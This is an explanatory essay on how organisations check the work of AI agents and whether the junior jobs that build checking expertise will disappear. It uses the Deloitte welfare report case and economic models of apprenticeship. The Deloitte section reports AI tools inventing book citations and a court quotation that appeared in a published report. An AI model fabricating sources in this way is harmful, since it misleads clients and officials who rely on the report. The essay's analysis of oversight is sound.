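# Supervising AI agents and training junior staff: who will be able to catch AI errors

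## How checking an AI agent differs from checking a junior

AI agents are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction, such as searching for documents, writing and running code, and drafting and revising reports. Organisations now give them work that junior staff used to do, and rely on a checker, the person responsible for finding errors in the work of an AI or a junior. A checker without domain expertise (knowledge of a field gained through training and practice, as opposed to skill with AI tools) may not notice when the AI is wrong. Many professionals acquired this expertise by doing junior work, so an organisation that stops giving that work to people may later have nobody who can check the AI.

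### The Deloitte report

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the rules and software behind automated penalties in the welfare system. The final report, dated 4 July 2025, was 237 pages long and cost about A$440,000.

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Documents released under FOI* (2025) include the journalist's enquiry of 22 August 2025 that brought the errors to light. The report cited two books by Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the University of Sydney, who confirmed that neither exists. One was cited on five different pages. An article by Carolyn Adams appeared not to exist, and one by Terry Carney had a false title. A second batch of the department's papers (Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Documents Released Under FOI* (2025)) shows that the journalist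 raised more serious errors five days later. The report misspelled a federal judge's name and quoted the judge from paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order on welfare debts, but the order has no such paragraphs. The case number in the footnote belongs to an unrelated migration case.

Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the same university as Crawford, noticed the problem when he saw a book attributed to her on a subject outside her field. "I'd never heard of the book and it sounded preposterous," he said (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*). He then asked colleagues whether the titles were theirs (Graell, 2025, *Deloitte returns thousands of dollars to the Australian government*). So he knew who works on Australian welfare law and roughly what each of them has written, and he could ask them in person.

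Deloitte's explanation of why its own review missed errors is in the Department of Finance's *Deloitte Letter* (2025). After the substantive work was over, staff used ChatGPT and an in-house tool running on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o for two "publishing related tasks", which were shortening a summary of the court case and completing and formatting citations to a style guide. Deloitte had trained its staff to compare such output with the sources, and said that a review had corrected some errors but not all. Six weeks later, the chief executive wrote in a letter of apology that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). Both statements can be true, since a reviewer can look at a document and still skip the prescribed steps. Deloitte did not explain in either letter who looked at the footnotes or what they compared them with, so any account of why the review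 missed the errors is partly a guess.

The best guess is that the errors came in when everyone, including the client, thought only formatting remained. On 1 July an official at the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations sent Deloitte a list of "formatting issues" in the draft, mostly in its footnotes, with nine entries on broken links and three on page numbers. If the invented books were already in that draft, a check for broken links would have missed them because their citations had no links.

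Someone entered a prompt and pasted the answer, so neither tool was working as an agent here. But the case is a fair place to start, because a junior would once have tidied the citations.

### The junior and the agent compared

If a junior takes three days to write a memo that a senior can read in an hour, the senior can keep up with several juniors. An agent may produce the same memo in minutes, and then forty more, so reading becomes the slow step. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced software developers supervise coding agents on their own projects. They had to add a waiting stage and a reviewing stage to an older model of how people supervise autopilots and industrial robots. They also found, from developers' discussions on Reddit, that maintaining an understanding of what the agents had done was a separate demand.

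Volume matters more with an agent because its bad work is harder to spot. A junior who has not understood the question often writes about it clumsily and leaves gaps, and a senior learns to read the clumsiness as a warning. Language models write fluently whether or not the content is right, so the senior loses that warning. The false Crawford references had a publisher, a year and a page range in the correct legal style, because the staff had asked the tool for that style. The senior also loses signs of doubt. A junior who cannot find a source will usually leave a note, ask someone or hand the work in late, though some will bluff. A user can instruct a model to mark what it is unsure of, but the footnotes that Deloitte printed had no such marks.

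A supervisor also learns what a particular junior can do. If she handles a hard contract well, her supervisor doesn't need to worry about her covering letter. An AI can do a hard task well and still fail at an easier one, and its results can vary even when the task stays the same. Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, gave OpenAI's ChatGPT Codex 5.2, a model since superseded, one statistical problem 20 times. The problem, from a 2016 competition, was to write a script, without seeing the data, that would estimate the effect of a treatment in 7,700 simulated datasets whose true effects the organisers knew. Three of the 20 scripts did not run. Eight did about as well as the middle rank of the PhD-level statisticians who had entered the competition. Five ran but were badly wrong, two of them by more than 100 billion standard deviations, because of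 conceptual mistakes such as weighting the sample incorrectly. A junior who could write one of the eight good scripts would be unlikely to write one of the five terrible ones a week later. This was one model and one task, and an agent that could run its code on real data would probably have caught the largest errors itself. Still, the test shows why one good result from an AI is weaker evidence about the next than it would be from a person.

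None of the 20 scripts used the family of methods that, according to Perrett and colleagues, has consistently been a top performer on this kind of problem, either. Copies of one model share the same gaps, whereas twenty juniors from different universities would have had different ones. If an organisation runs that model on thousands of files, the same omission can therefore appear in all of them. However, a repeated error is easier to find by sampling, and one fix can cover every later file.

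A junior remembers being corrected, at least after the second time, and applies the lesson to cases that nobody mentioned. A deployed model does not ordinarily learn from a user's correction in that way, so the correction lasts only if somebody writes it down. The developers whom Park and colleagues observed turned guidance they kept repeating into reusable files that the agent reads on later tasks. Unlike a junior's knowledge, the guidance in these files is not lost through resignation or forgetting. But the files will not develop into checkers, whereas a junior who is corrected improves and may be correcting others in ten years.

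A junior also has a job and a reputation to lose, which gives them a reason to be careful. An AI has neither, so only the people around it answer for the result. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations demanded that Deloitte repay A$97,587.11, the last instalment of its fee for a report on the welfare system, and complained that nobody had told it that AI caused the errors. Deloitte agreed to repay. A partner later left the firm, according to The Australian Financial Review's *Deloitte Partner Exits Following AI-Generated Error-Riddled Welfare System Report* (2025).

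An agent is easier to supervise than a junior in several ways. An organisation can test it on a thousand tasks with known answers before giving it a real one, which no junior would accept. It can keep a complete record of what the agent did, and it can have the work redone from scratch cheaply and without hurting anyone's feelings. Agents also do not get tired partway through a long document. The Deloitte tools ran on models that were already old in 2025, so the case is a poor guide to how often a current model cites a book that does not exist.

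### Three ways to check

A checker can redo the work, test it against an outside standard, or judge whether it is plausible. These methods need very different amounts of domain expertise.

Redoing means producing the answer independently and comparing it with the AI's. The checker needs the same expertise as someone doing the job without AI, and the work uses up the time that the AI saved. Redoing is practical for a sample of the work, or where a mistake would have serious consequences.

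An outside standard is anything that settles the matter without relying on the checker's own judgement, such as a library catalogue, a court's website, a test suite for software, or a total that has to add up. Applying one often takes no expertise. In October 2026 Deloitte was in trouble again, over an A$166,000 study for Western Australia on merging three universities. Stanciuc (2026), in *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report*, reports that the study contained invented references, which a Reddit post had flagged, and that its appendix gave the sum of two costs as A$399m when they came to A$659m. Anyone with a calculator could have caught the wrong total, though nobody has established that AI did the sum.

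A clerk could have caught most of the false citations in the 2025 report by looking each one up. Officials at the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations later did this line by line, and their table shows what the method catches and what it misses. They found the missing books and articles, and also small slips such as two authors with their first names swapped. But an official took the title of one invented Crawford book for a mistake and supplied the title of a real book instead. One article by Carney is listed under two different law journals, and both entries are marked "Accurate", though they can hardly both be right. A catalogue also can't show whether a source supports the sentence that cites it, because someone has to read and understand the source to judge that. The journalist pointed out in an enquiry, for example, that Deloitte had used Carney's article to justify a principle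 of modular design, when the real article is an argument about conditions on welfare payments.

Choosing the standard also takes expertise. The statisticians in the competition had true answers to measure against only because the organisers had built the data. An analyst with real data doesn't have those answers, so they must know which tests would expose a bad method.

Judging plausibility means reading the work and asking whether it fits with what one already knows. Rudge did this. It is fast and can catch errors that nobody thought to test for, but it depends almost entirely on domain expertise. The mildest of the five bad scripts produced estimates that were off by about three standard deviations, when an effect of 0.8 already counts as large. A statistician would question such a number, but a manager who has never worked with effect sizes would have no reason to.

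Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, also does the most damage here. People may act on a wrong answer or fail to notice a problem that the machine did not flag. Experts are prone to this too, and only experiments can show how often experts and non-experts catch errors in practice.

The Deloitte case is therefore weaker evidence for the need for experts than it first appears, because Deloitte had people who could look up a book. It took an expert to notice, without any prompting, that something was wrong, and to see which errors mattered. Castanet's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors* reports that Rudge thought the invented quotation far more serious than the invented books, because the document was in effect an audit of whether the department was obeying the law.

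### Where the expertise comes from

No manual would have told Rudge that Lisa Burton Crawford had not written the book. His sense that the title was absurd is an example of tacit knowledge, which is practical know-how that people cannot fully write down and that they learn by working beside someone who has it. The philosopher Michael Polanyi, who named the idea, summed it up by saying that we can know more than we can tell.

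People usually pass it on through apprenticeship, which here means any arrangement, formal or not, in which a novice does useful low-level work in return for learning from experts. A trainee lawyer who spends two years on footnotes learns who writes what and which journals are serious. She picks this up from the work without anyone setting out to teach her, and the firm pays for it without having to decide to, because it needs the footnotes anyway.

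*Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes what happens when machines take over such work in industrial plants and on flight decks. She argued that designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to the operator, who must watch for faults and take over when the system fails. Those are the hardest parts of the job, and doing them well depends on regular practice in running the plant by hand, which automation removes. She noted that the automated plants of her day got by because their operators had once run them manually, but the next generation would have no chance to acquire those skills. Better automation also fails less often, which gives operators even less practice, so the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training.

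Bainbridge's argument covers two different losses. One is deskilling, where a person loses a skill because a machine now does the work. The other is a failure of skill formation, where a person doesn't acquire the skill in the first place because a machine does the work they would have practised on. The worry about junior staff is mainly the second. The parallel with plant operators is not exact, because an operator may have only minutes to act, whereas someone checking a report generally has days and can look things up. Bainbridge recommended training, including practice on simulators, so she did not think the loss was inevitable.

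### The chain of claims

Put together, the worry about future checkers is an argument in five steps:

1. Checking AI work needs domain expertise.
2. People gain that expertise by doing junior work.
3. AI agents take over the junior work.
4. Firms will not replace the training that the work used to provide.
5. So competent checkers become scarce.

The fifth follows only if the first four all hold to a fair degree. Even then, the shortage would come late, because today's senior staff learned their trade before the agents arrived and will keep working for years.

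People who expect competent checkers to become scarce accept every claim in the chain. They stress the fourth, because a rival may poach a worker whose general training another firm paid for. Those who think training will adapt reject the fourth claim. They expect firms, schools and professions to find other ways to produce experts once the old way stops working. Some of them also doubt the second claim, since years of work on footnotes may never have been an efficient way to learn law. Those who expect machines to do the checking dispute the first claim. If other AI systems can find the errors, or can help people judge work they could not judge alone (researchers call such methods scalable oversight), a shortage of human experts need not leave AI work unchecked. People's views on the third claim depend more on how they read the hiring data than on which of these outlooks they hold.

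## The case that fewer people will be able to check AI work

People who expect a shortage of checkers mostly think today's experts are well placed to supervise AI. A law partner who spent her twenties reviewing contracts can spot a missing clause in an agent's draft. According to Brookings' *Borrowed expertise*, such experts get a lot out of AI partly because they spent years on the practice that AI now lets others skip, and the senior experts who should replace them will "not arrive on schedule".

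Since long before AI, economists have had a reason to doubt that needing experts will lead firms to train them.

### The poaching problem

In the 1960s the economist Gary Becker asked who would pay for training that is useful to every employer in a field. A firm that pays for it must then match rivals' offers to the trained worker or lose her, so it doesn't get its money back. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, illustrates this poaching problem with Goldman Sachs, which has little reason to spend millions training analysts whom JPMorgan could then hire.

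In Becker's account, workers still have good reason to pay for their own training, because it raises their earnings for the rest of their careers. The simplest way to pay is to accept a low wage while learning. But there is a limit to how low a wage can go. Few new graduates could afford to buy several years of a partner's attention, and few lenders would advance the money. They can offer their time instead, and most professions had plenty of dull work that needed doing.

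Law firms made money from juniors while training them. In Garicano's example, a firm bills a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour, and juniors bill about 2,000 hours a year. If clients pay for all of those hours, she brings in $800,000 to $1.2 million a year while learning the job through the work itself. The firm keeps what is left after her salary and other costs. If a rival hires her after five years, the firm has already recovered what it spent on her.

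If AI can review contracts, clients have no reason to pay a firm's rates for a junior to do it. The firm then loses the income that used to cover the cost of training. Becker's explanation for why firms hold back on training was that a rival may hire the trained worker. In what Garicano calls the "AI-Becker problem", firms also hold back because the untrained worker produces nothing of value in the meantime.

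Garicano links this to checking AI work through the "supervision threshold", an idea he is developing with Jin Li and Yanhui Wu of the University of Hong Kong. Someone below the threshold can draft a standard non-disclosure agreement or write a script that cleans data, but AI can do those things too, and she doesn't know enough to supervise it. Someone above it can tell when an unusual deal needs its own contract language, or when code that runs has a security hole, and she can use AI to apply her judgement to far more work. People used to learn enough to get above the threshold by doing routine jobs. Garicano also expects the threshold to keep rising as AI improves, so each new cohort would have to learn more before anyone had a commercial reason to employ them.

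### How a novice pays for knowledge

Garicano and the economist Luis Rayo had studied this kind of bargain for years before AI threatened it. Their 2013 paper, *Relational Knowledge Transfers*, starts with one expert and one novice. The expert has general knowledge and can pass on as much of it as she likes, at any time, at no cost to herself. The novice has no knowledge or money. Neither can make a binding promise, so the novice can leave at any time with what he has learned and work for himself.

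If the expert teaches the novice everything on the first day, he has no reason to stay and she gets nothing, but if she teaches him nothing, he can't produce anything for her. Her best plan is to teach him enough at the start to make him useful, without asking for anything in return, and then to teach him the rest gradually, so that he stays to learn more while handing over everything he produces.

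Some arithmetic shows how gradual this has to be. Let a fully trained person produce 100 a year, and let the interest rate be 10%, compounded continuously. Suppose that n years of training remain. If the novice leaves today, he produces at his current level, y, for good. If he stays, he earns nothing for n years and then keeps 100 a year for good, which is worth as much to him today as an immediate and permanent income of 100 × e^(−0.1n). The expert teaches him as much as she can without making him want to leave, so she sets

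y = 100 × e^(−0.1n).

With ten years to go he can produce 37 a year, with five to go 61, and with one to go 90. His output therefore grows at the rate of interest until he knows everything.

The expert also chooses how long the training lasts. The novice's later output is larger, but she has to wait longer for it, and because his output grows at exactly the rate at which she discounts it, the two effects cancel. Every year of his work is worth the same to her at the outset, namely 100 × e^(−0.1n), where n is now the full length of the training. Her total is

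n × 100 × e^(−0.1n).

A five-year training would bring her 303, a ten-year training 368 and a twenty-year training 271. The best length in years is one divided by the interest rate, which here gives ten. At that length, the novice's starting output is the full output of 100 divided by Euler's number, e (about 2.718), or about 37. A different interest rate would change the best length but not this starting output.

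Garicano and Rayo (2017) call this the "1/e rule" in the *American Economic Review* version of *Relational knowledge transfers*. The expert trains the novice for free until he can produce 1/e of full output, and he then works in exchange for the rest of his knowledge. They point out that this is inefficiently slow. In the model, the expert could teach everything at once, and she spreads the training out only because that is how she gets paid.

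### When AI does the earliest work

*Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) adds AI to this bargain. AI does the simplest work, so a novice's labour has no value until he knows enough to outperform it. As Rayo says in Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), "the currency that apprentices are using to buy knowledge is vanishing". AI may also make a fully trained person more productive, which would make more knowledge worth learning.

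Garicano and Rayo combine both effects in the expertise leverage ratio, R, which is the output of a fully trained graduate divided by the output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If a trained lawyer with AI produces work worth $600,000 a year, and a junior who only just improves on the AI produces $200,000, the ratio is 3. Garicano's 2025 conference slides, *AI and the Future of Talent*, divide by the value of AI working alone instead. The two definitions give nearly the same number, since someone who only just outperforms AI produces about what the AI does.

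The threshold for R is e because, without AI, the expert's best plan was to bring the novice up to 1/e of full output for free. If R is above e, AI produces less than 1/e of full output, so this free teaching already lifts the novice above AI's level and the terms of the bargain stay the same. If R is below e, the expert has to give away more knowledge before the novice's work is worth anything. That leaves her less to sell, so the training is shorter. It lasts as long as his output takes to grow from AI's level to the full level at the rate of interest, which is ln(R) divided by the interest rate. Garicano and Rayo noted in 2013, without AI in mind, that a novice who arrives able to produce more than 1/e of full output gets nothing for free and then follows the same path of growth.

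The table applies these formulas at the same 10% interest rate. The last column is the present value of everything the novice hands over, assuming a fully trained person produces 100 a year.

| Expertise leverage ratio | Novice's output when paid work starts | Length of training | Total payment to the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 37 | 10 years | 368 |
| 2 | 50 | 6.9 years | 347 |
| 1.5 | 67 | 4.1 years | 270 |

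At a 5% interest rate, every training length would double, to an implausible 20 years in the top row, so the pattern is more informative than the individual numbers. As the ratio falls from 4 to 2, an expert's payment drops by only about 6%. Below 2 it drops quickly, reaching zero at a ratio of 1, where a trained person adds nothing to what AI can do.

Shorter training can be an improvement in this model, because training took too long to begin with and the novice still learns everything the expert knows. A ratio of 2 produces a fully trained expert three years sooner. But the basic model leaves out costs that could make training unprofitable. Suppose that recruiting a graduate and bringing her up to the level of AI costs the firm 300. Training still pays at a ratio of 2, but at 1.5 the firm would lose money by hiring her. Garicano also says in the slides that the risk of collapse below the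 threshold is greatest where onboarding is expensive. The model therefore predicts that training in a profession would get shorter for a while and could then stop altogether.

Garicano and Rayo find that if the ratio is above e, a career is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as it was before AI. Below e it still can be, if AI has raised the output of fully trained people enough, so the collapse is not inevitable there either. On the figures in the table, their output would have to rise by about 6% at a ratio of 2 and about 36% at 1.5. Rayo describes the outcome as a race between the floor, the level a novice has to reach to be useful, and the ceiling, what a trained person can do. To find out which is winning, a company would have to measure what its experts produce with AI and what the AI produces alone. *Kellogg Insight* explains the calculation but gives no estimate for any profession.

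The result depends mainly on the novice's lack of money and the absence of binding promises. A novice who could borrow, or credibly promise to repay the firm from later earnings, would not need to exchange menial work for training. The expert in the model profits from selling knowledge, so the model is a poor fit for a public hospital that trains doctors because it will need them.

If good checkers become scarce and valuable, a trained person can earn more, so the ratio rises and training becomes profitable again. This is a further difficulty for anyone who uses the model to predict a shortage of checkers. The ratio is lowest where a trained person adds little to what AI can do alone, and one might expect a shortage of experts to matter least in those fields. Anyone predicting a shortage therefore needs to explain why a firm's earnings from a checker would not reflect her value to everyone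 else.

### Novices with weaker mentors

Enrique Ide, an economist at IESE Business School in Barcelona, reaches a pessimistic result in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2026), even though the number of junior jobs does not fall. The paper focuses on which expert each novice learns from.

Ide first explains why novices cannot simply pay to work under the best people. Novices want tacit knowledge, which nobody can fully write down, so no court can establish whether an expert taught what she promised. The knowledge exists only in the novice's head, so no lender can seize it if he stops repaying. Novices therefore can't borrow against their future earnings, and they have no savings. The most they can offer a sought-after mentor is to work for nothing or, in practice, to work very long hours for their pay. Ide cites junior investment bankers, who routinely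 work 100 to 110 hours a week.

Everyone in the model works for two periods, first as a novice and then as an expert. An expert runs one project made up of routine tasks. Machines can do some of the tasks, and do them better than novices can, so she hires novices for the rest. Each novice ends up exactly as skilled as the expert he worked for.

Suppose a project needs four novices, and there are as many novices as experts. Only a quarter of the experts can then have a team, and because novices want to learn from the best, the top quarter get the teams. If a better machine reduces the need to three novices per project, the novices whom the best experts no longer need go to work with experts who previously couldn't staff a project. A third of all experts now have teams. Three-quarters of the novices still learn from someone in the top quarter, but the rest learn from experts ranked just below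 it.

Output rises straight away, because the machines are productive and more experts are running projects. But the next generation of experts is less skilled than it would otherwise have been, and then trains the generation after that. Ide shows that long-run growth depends on the number of novices per expert and on how many people are far above average. If skills follow a Pareto distribution, which has a long upper tail and is the shape that his economy settles into, skill grows in each generation by a factor of

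s^(1/α),

where s is the number of novices per expert and a smaller α means a longer tail. Taking α as 4 for illustration, skill rises by 41% a generation with four novices per expert and by 32% with three. Over five generations it multiplies by 5.7 in one case and 3.9 in the other. With only one novice per expert, skill would stop improving.

Replacing novices with machines can leave people worse off overall because novices cannot borrow. Those who lose their places would pay the best experts to keep them on, particularly as automation has made expertise more valuable, but they already work for nothing and have no cash to offer. The best experts therefore have no reason to consider what those novices would have gone on to earn. They would choose machines even over free labour, because the most skilled experts gain the most from a more productive machine.

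The result could reverse if automation also reduces the time it takes to supervise a project, because an expert could then run more projects at once. In the example, each project now needs three novices instead of four, so an expert who goes from one project to more than one and a third has more novices than before. If the best experts take on enough extra projects to do this, a larger share of novices learn from them and growth speeds up. Technology that creates new tasks for novices has the same effect.

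Ide thinks the early evidence fits displacement better than expansion. He suggests this may be because current AI saves too little time, or because experts run out of attention before they can take on more projects. But he acknowledges that there is hardly any direct evidence on where displaced novices go, beyond reports that some graduates are taking jobs at smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them. His assumption that mentors matter has better support. He cites a study by Emanuel and colleagues of office closures at a Fortune 500 company, which found that younger engineers who sat near experienced colleagues got more feedback and later wrote better code.

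Ide's model predicts that people will be less good at checking AI work than they could have been, but not that there will be fewer of them, because all of its novices find jobs and become experts. Counts of junior jobs, which are what most of the research on AI and hiring measures, would not show this loss of skill. However, skill still rises in his baseline model, only more slowly. Whether this would cause a shortage of capable checkers depends on how quickly the work they check becomes harder.

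### Careers that pay too late

Garicano, Rayo and Ide all blame a failure in the market for training, which loans to trainees might fix. But *Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) shows that the supply of experienced workers can fall even when people can borrow freely and every market works perfectly.

Their workers also live for two periods. They can work in a traditional sector, which pays the same throughout, or in a modern one, where they must work as juniors before they can be seniors. Machines can replace juniors but not seniors. Firms adopt machines once a machine costs less than a junior's wage, and competition then holds the junior wage down to the cost of the machine. Seniors earn more because their help is now cheaper.

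Suppose that senior work accounts for 60% of the value of output in the model. Before automation, a junior earns 0.40 and a senior 0.60. If machines cut the junior wage by a tenth, to 0.36, the model's wage equations put the senior wage at about 0.64. Total career earnings rise slightly, but the loss comes in the first half of a career and the gain in the second, so someone who values money in the second half even 10% less than money in the first is worse off. Some people who would have entered the profession therefore do something else, which leaves fewer seniors a generation later.

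Asriyan and colleagues call this "so-so" automation, meaning automation that is only just good enough to be worth adopting. They prove that it always lowers long-run output in their model, while much better automation raises it. If machines bring the junior wage down to 0.10, the senior wage rises to about 1.51, which would draw most people into the profession even if they had to wait to earn that wage. Their result therefore predicts a shortage of experienced people when AI is only slightly cheaper than juniors, but the shortage goes away if AI becomes much cheaper.

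In Asriyan and colleagues' model, people who are already senior when the machines arrive gain from the higher senior wage without having lived on the lower junior one. The paper shows that any policy that prevented the fall in output would make somebody worse off, which leaves little for governments to correct. It finds some support for the mechanism in US Census data on robots and software, where industries whose automation fell mostly on junior work lost more employment afterwards. However, robots and software are not AI agents, and the finding concerns total employment in an industry, so it does not show directly that those industries ran short of experienced staff.

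The argument depends mostly on the assumption that nobody can reach a senior job without first doing the junior one. If a university course or a simulator could replace the junior job, young people would not have to accept the low junior wage to get the high senior one.

### When checking costs more than doing

The models so far cover the supply of experts. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) adds the demand for checking. It offers a reason why firms might not pay for checking, which the pessimistic case had lacked.

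They compare two costs. The cost of automating a task falls as computing gets cheaper and as AI systems accumulate knowledge. The cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly, in their account, because it depends on human time and experience, and because some mistakes only come to light long afterwards. The gap between what agents can do and what people can afford to check therefore keeps growing. They sort work into four zones according to these two costs:

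| | People can afford to check it | People cannot afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| Hard to automate | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

Catalini and colleagues point out that the first popular uses of AI, such as chat, images and short pieces of code, were in the Safe Industrial Zone, where a person can judge the result in seconds. Agents that work on longer tasks with more at stake move into the Runaway Risk Zone, where work is almost free to produce but checking it properly would cost more than the user is willing to spend.

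Two processes make this worse over time. The "Missing Junior Loop" is the loss of apprenticeship, which leaves fewer people who can check AI work later. The "Codifier's Curse" affects existing experts. A senior tax adviser who records how she resolves difficult cases is helping to build her own replacement, because she gives her firm data to train an AI on her judgement. It may well still be in her interest to do this while the firm is paying her for it.

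Catalini and colleagues argue that a firm can profit more by using agents whose work it can no longer check than by giving them up, because it keeps the savings while much of the harm falls on others. Suppose a check costs $30, one report in twenty contains a serious error, and each such error does $1,000 of damage. An unchecked report then does $50 of damage on average, so checking is worthwhile for society. But if the firm bears only a fifth of the damage, skipping the check saves it $30 and costs it $10 on average. It would gain from checking only if it had to bear more than three-fifths of the damage. For comparison, Deloitte refunded about 22% of its fee for the Australian welfare report, although the damage to its reputation may have been much larger.

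This also answers the objection that scarcity would make training profitable again. If firms can profit from leaving work unchecked, they will not pay much for someone who is good at checking. Her skill then adds little to what she can earn for an employer, so Garicano and Rayo's ratio stays low and training her loses money, however much everyone else would gain from it. In this combined version, firms stop training people and aren't hurt by the shortage, because the losses from errors fall on others. It is probably the most worrying form of the argument, and also the one that legislation could affect most directly, since making firms liable for their agents' errors would immediately reduce the profit from leaving work unchecked.

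The weakest part of Catalini and colleagues' argument is the assumption that checking stays expensive. This holds when someone has to judge whether work is plausible, but much less well when the work can be compared with an outside standard, because software can look up a citation or run a test for almost nothing. They argue that AI could not take over the rest of the checking because AI systems share blind spots and would give people false confidence. If they are wrong about that, most of the shortage they predict would not matter.

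### Experts who lose the skill, and firms that don't notice

In the models of apprenticeship, today's experts keep their skills, which would give firms years to respond. Some engineers and researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have given a reason to doubt that firms have that long. *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025), which draws on a survey and interviews with the company's staff, describes a "paradox of supervision", in which using Claude well requires supervising it, and supervising it requires the coding skills that people may lose by relying on it.

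Becker's and Ide's arguments are about skill formation, whereas this one is about deskilling. An engineer with fifteen years' experience might get worse at checking work while her title and salary stay the same, and her firm would still count her among the people who can catch an agent's mistakes. The study is evidence that people who work with AI all day worry about this. It relied on self-reports, so it doesn't measure how much skill anyone has lost, and experiments on learning are a better guide to that. The paradox would disappear if people kept up their skills in some other way, such as regularly doing part of the work unaided.

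People might also put less effort into learning. In a 2026 model by Acemoglu and co-authors, as Ide summarises it, agentic AI can replace human effort to learn and so reduce the stock of public knowledge. A junior could have a job and an excellent mentor and still learn little, because she can get the answer without understanding it. The result depends on AI being a substitute for learning. If AI made study more rewarding, by explaining things well or by raising the value of what people know, the effect would presumably reverse.

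According to Ide, a 2026 model by Friebel and co-authors deals with the number of juniors a firm employs for each senior, and predicts that the arrival of AI leads to hiring freezes and then to swings in employment while firms adjust. A firm that suddenly needed two juniors per senior instead of four would have too many juniors, so it would stop recruiting. Some years later it would have hardly anyone ready for promotion and would have to recruit heavily. This prediction is milder than Garicano's because the swings are temporary, so a profession could be short of checkers for a decade and then recover.

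How long a shortage lasted would also depend on how soon firms saw it coming. In *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, Rohde (2026) argues that they would see it late, because fluent AI output leads managers to believe they have replaced the ability behind the work when they have replaced only the documents or code. Nothing seems wrong in normal conditions, so they keep hiring fewer people, and they discover what they lost when something unusual breaks and nobody understands why. Rohde relies on other people's research and has no new data, so his account is plausible but unproven. If he is right, a firm that stopped hiring juniors in 2026 might not see the problem until the early 2030s. It would then have to wait years for new recruits to learn the job, or try to poach experienced people from rivals that had stopped hiring juniors at the same time.

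## The case that training will adapt

A profession can keep producing experts after AI takes over its junior work if people can learn the profession without that work and somebody is willing to pay to teach them another way. Those who expect training to adapt have better answers about the learning than about the money.

### How much the drudgery taught

Rayo treats dull junior work mainly as something juniors do in exchange for training, a "necessary evil" in the words of Kellogg Insight. On this view, a law firm that gives its filing to an AI takes away the work a junior offers in exchange for her training, but hardly any of the training itself.

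Apprentices complained about this bargain long before AI. In 1790, Thomas Jefferson wrote to a young cousin that in law apprenticeships "the services expected in return have been more than the instructions have been worth" (quoted in Bryant, 2001, *Reading the Law in the Office of Calvin Fletcher*). John Adams spent two years in a Massachusetts lawyer's office and still felt unable to draft a writ, which he blamed partly on his master's neglect.

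Vivek Soundararajan, who studies work and equality at the University of Bath, describes the chores in *AI could mark the end of young people learning on the job* as boring but essential tasks that juniors learned from. Part of their value was that they put novices near experts. Beane, in *Why the Expert-Novice Bond Matters in the Age of Intelligent Technology*, imagines a sculptor's apprentice in ancient Athens who spends his days fetching lumber and hauling marble. Hauling marble teaches him little about carving it, but it gives him a reason to be in the workshop. McKinsey's *Building expertise in the age of AI* uses the example of Peggy Olson, the assistant in the television series *Mad Men* who becomes an advertising agency's copy chief. She started with routine work that kept her in the room while others exercised judgement. A firm that automates the chores needs to give juniors another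 reason to be near experts.

Some chores also taught students the substance of the work. According to the Federal Bar Association (2013), most early American law students learned by copying documents and drafting pleadings, the papers that set out each side's case. Unlike copying, drafting a pleading makes a student decide what to claim and on what grounds. The argument that AI only removes drudgery is therefore convincing for an AI that formats footnotes, but weak for an agent that writes the first draft of a contract.

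### How lawyers trained after the typewriter

American law lost much of its junior work once before. Calvin Fletcher, the first lawyer to practise in Indianapolis, trained at least a dozen apprentices between the 1820s and the 1840s, usually for about three years each. Bryant reconstructed the arrangement from Fletcher's detailed diary. The apprentices copied letters and documents, carried messages and money on horseback, and about once a week recited a lesson from Blackstone's *Commentaries*, the standard textbook of English law. As Fletcher's business grew, copying took up more of their time, and several left the office to study.

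Oller (2020) describes a similar bargain in nineteenth-century New York, where clerks worked unpaid for a few years in return for a desk and the use of the partners' library. Typewriters went on sale in the 1870s, and around 1900 law firms began replacing male copyists with female typists and stenographers. A good typist produced about 100 words a minute and a good copyist about 30, according to the historian Michael Hoeflich (University of Kansas, *Professor's article traces technological changes to the law office*, 2013).

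The legal profession found other ways to train people. Paul Cravath, who became a partner in a New York firm in 1899, thought the old arrangement produced mediocrity. He hired the best law students, paid them, trained them carefully and worked them extremely hard, then either made them partners or let them go. Universities took over much of the teaching of legal principles. According to the University of Virginia School of Law's *The Current Crisis in American Legal Education*, by the 1950s most state bars required newcomers to have attended an accredited law school. Newcomers also had to pass increasingly rigorous examinations.

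The typewriter explains only part of this change. Scriveners, who were respected and well paid, did much of the copying, so the machine replaced them as well as trainees. According to the encyclopedia article *Law Schools*, apprenticeship also began to decline after the Civil War, which ended in 1865, about twenty years before New York firms gave up longhand. Bryant points instead to the growing complexity of legal practice, which made students want a more systematic education than they could get between errands. The new system also took decades to build. American University's *Back to the Future* notes that many states did not make law school mandatory until the twentieth century, and that some, including California, still let people study in a law office instead.

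The parallel with AI is weakest in the work that juniors took up next. A typewriter could only put down words a lawyer had already chosen, so young lawyers still had research and drafting to do. Cravath could afford to pay them because that work was useful to clients, but AI can now do a lot of it. A profession can replace one kind of junior work with a better kind, as law did, but lawyers may not find a third kind so easily.

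### AI as a teacher

An AI can comment within seconds on every draft a junior writes, whereas a senior may have twenty minutes a week to do so. Focused Chaos' *We're About to Lose the Apprenticeship Layer*, a newsletter article, describes using AI to review new employees' work against company standards and industry rules, which could "train the analyst in real time". The article is one practitioner's impression and includes no measurement of what anyone learned.

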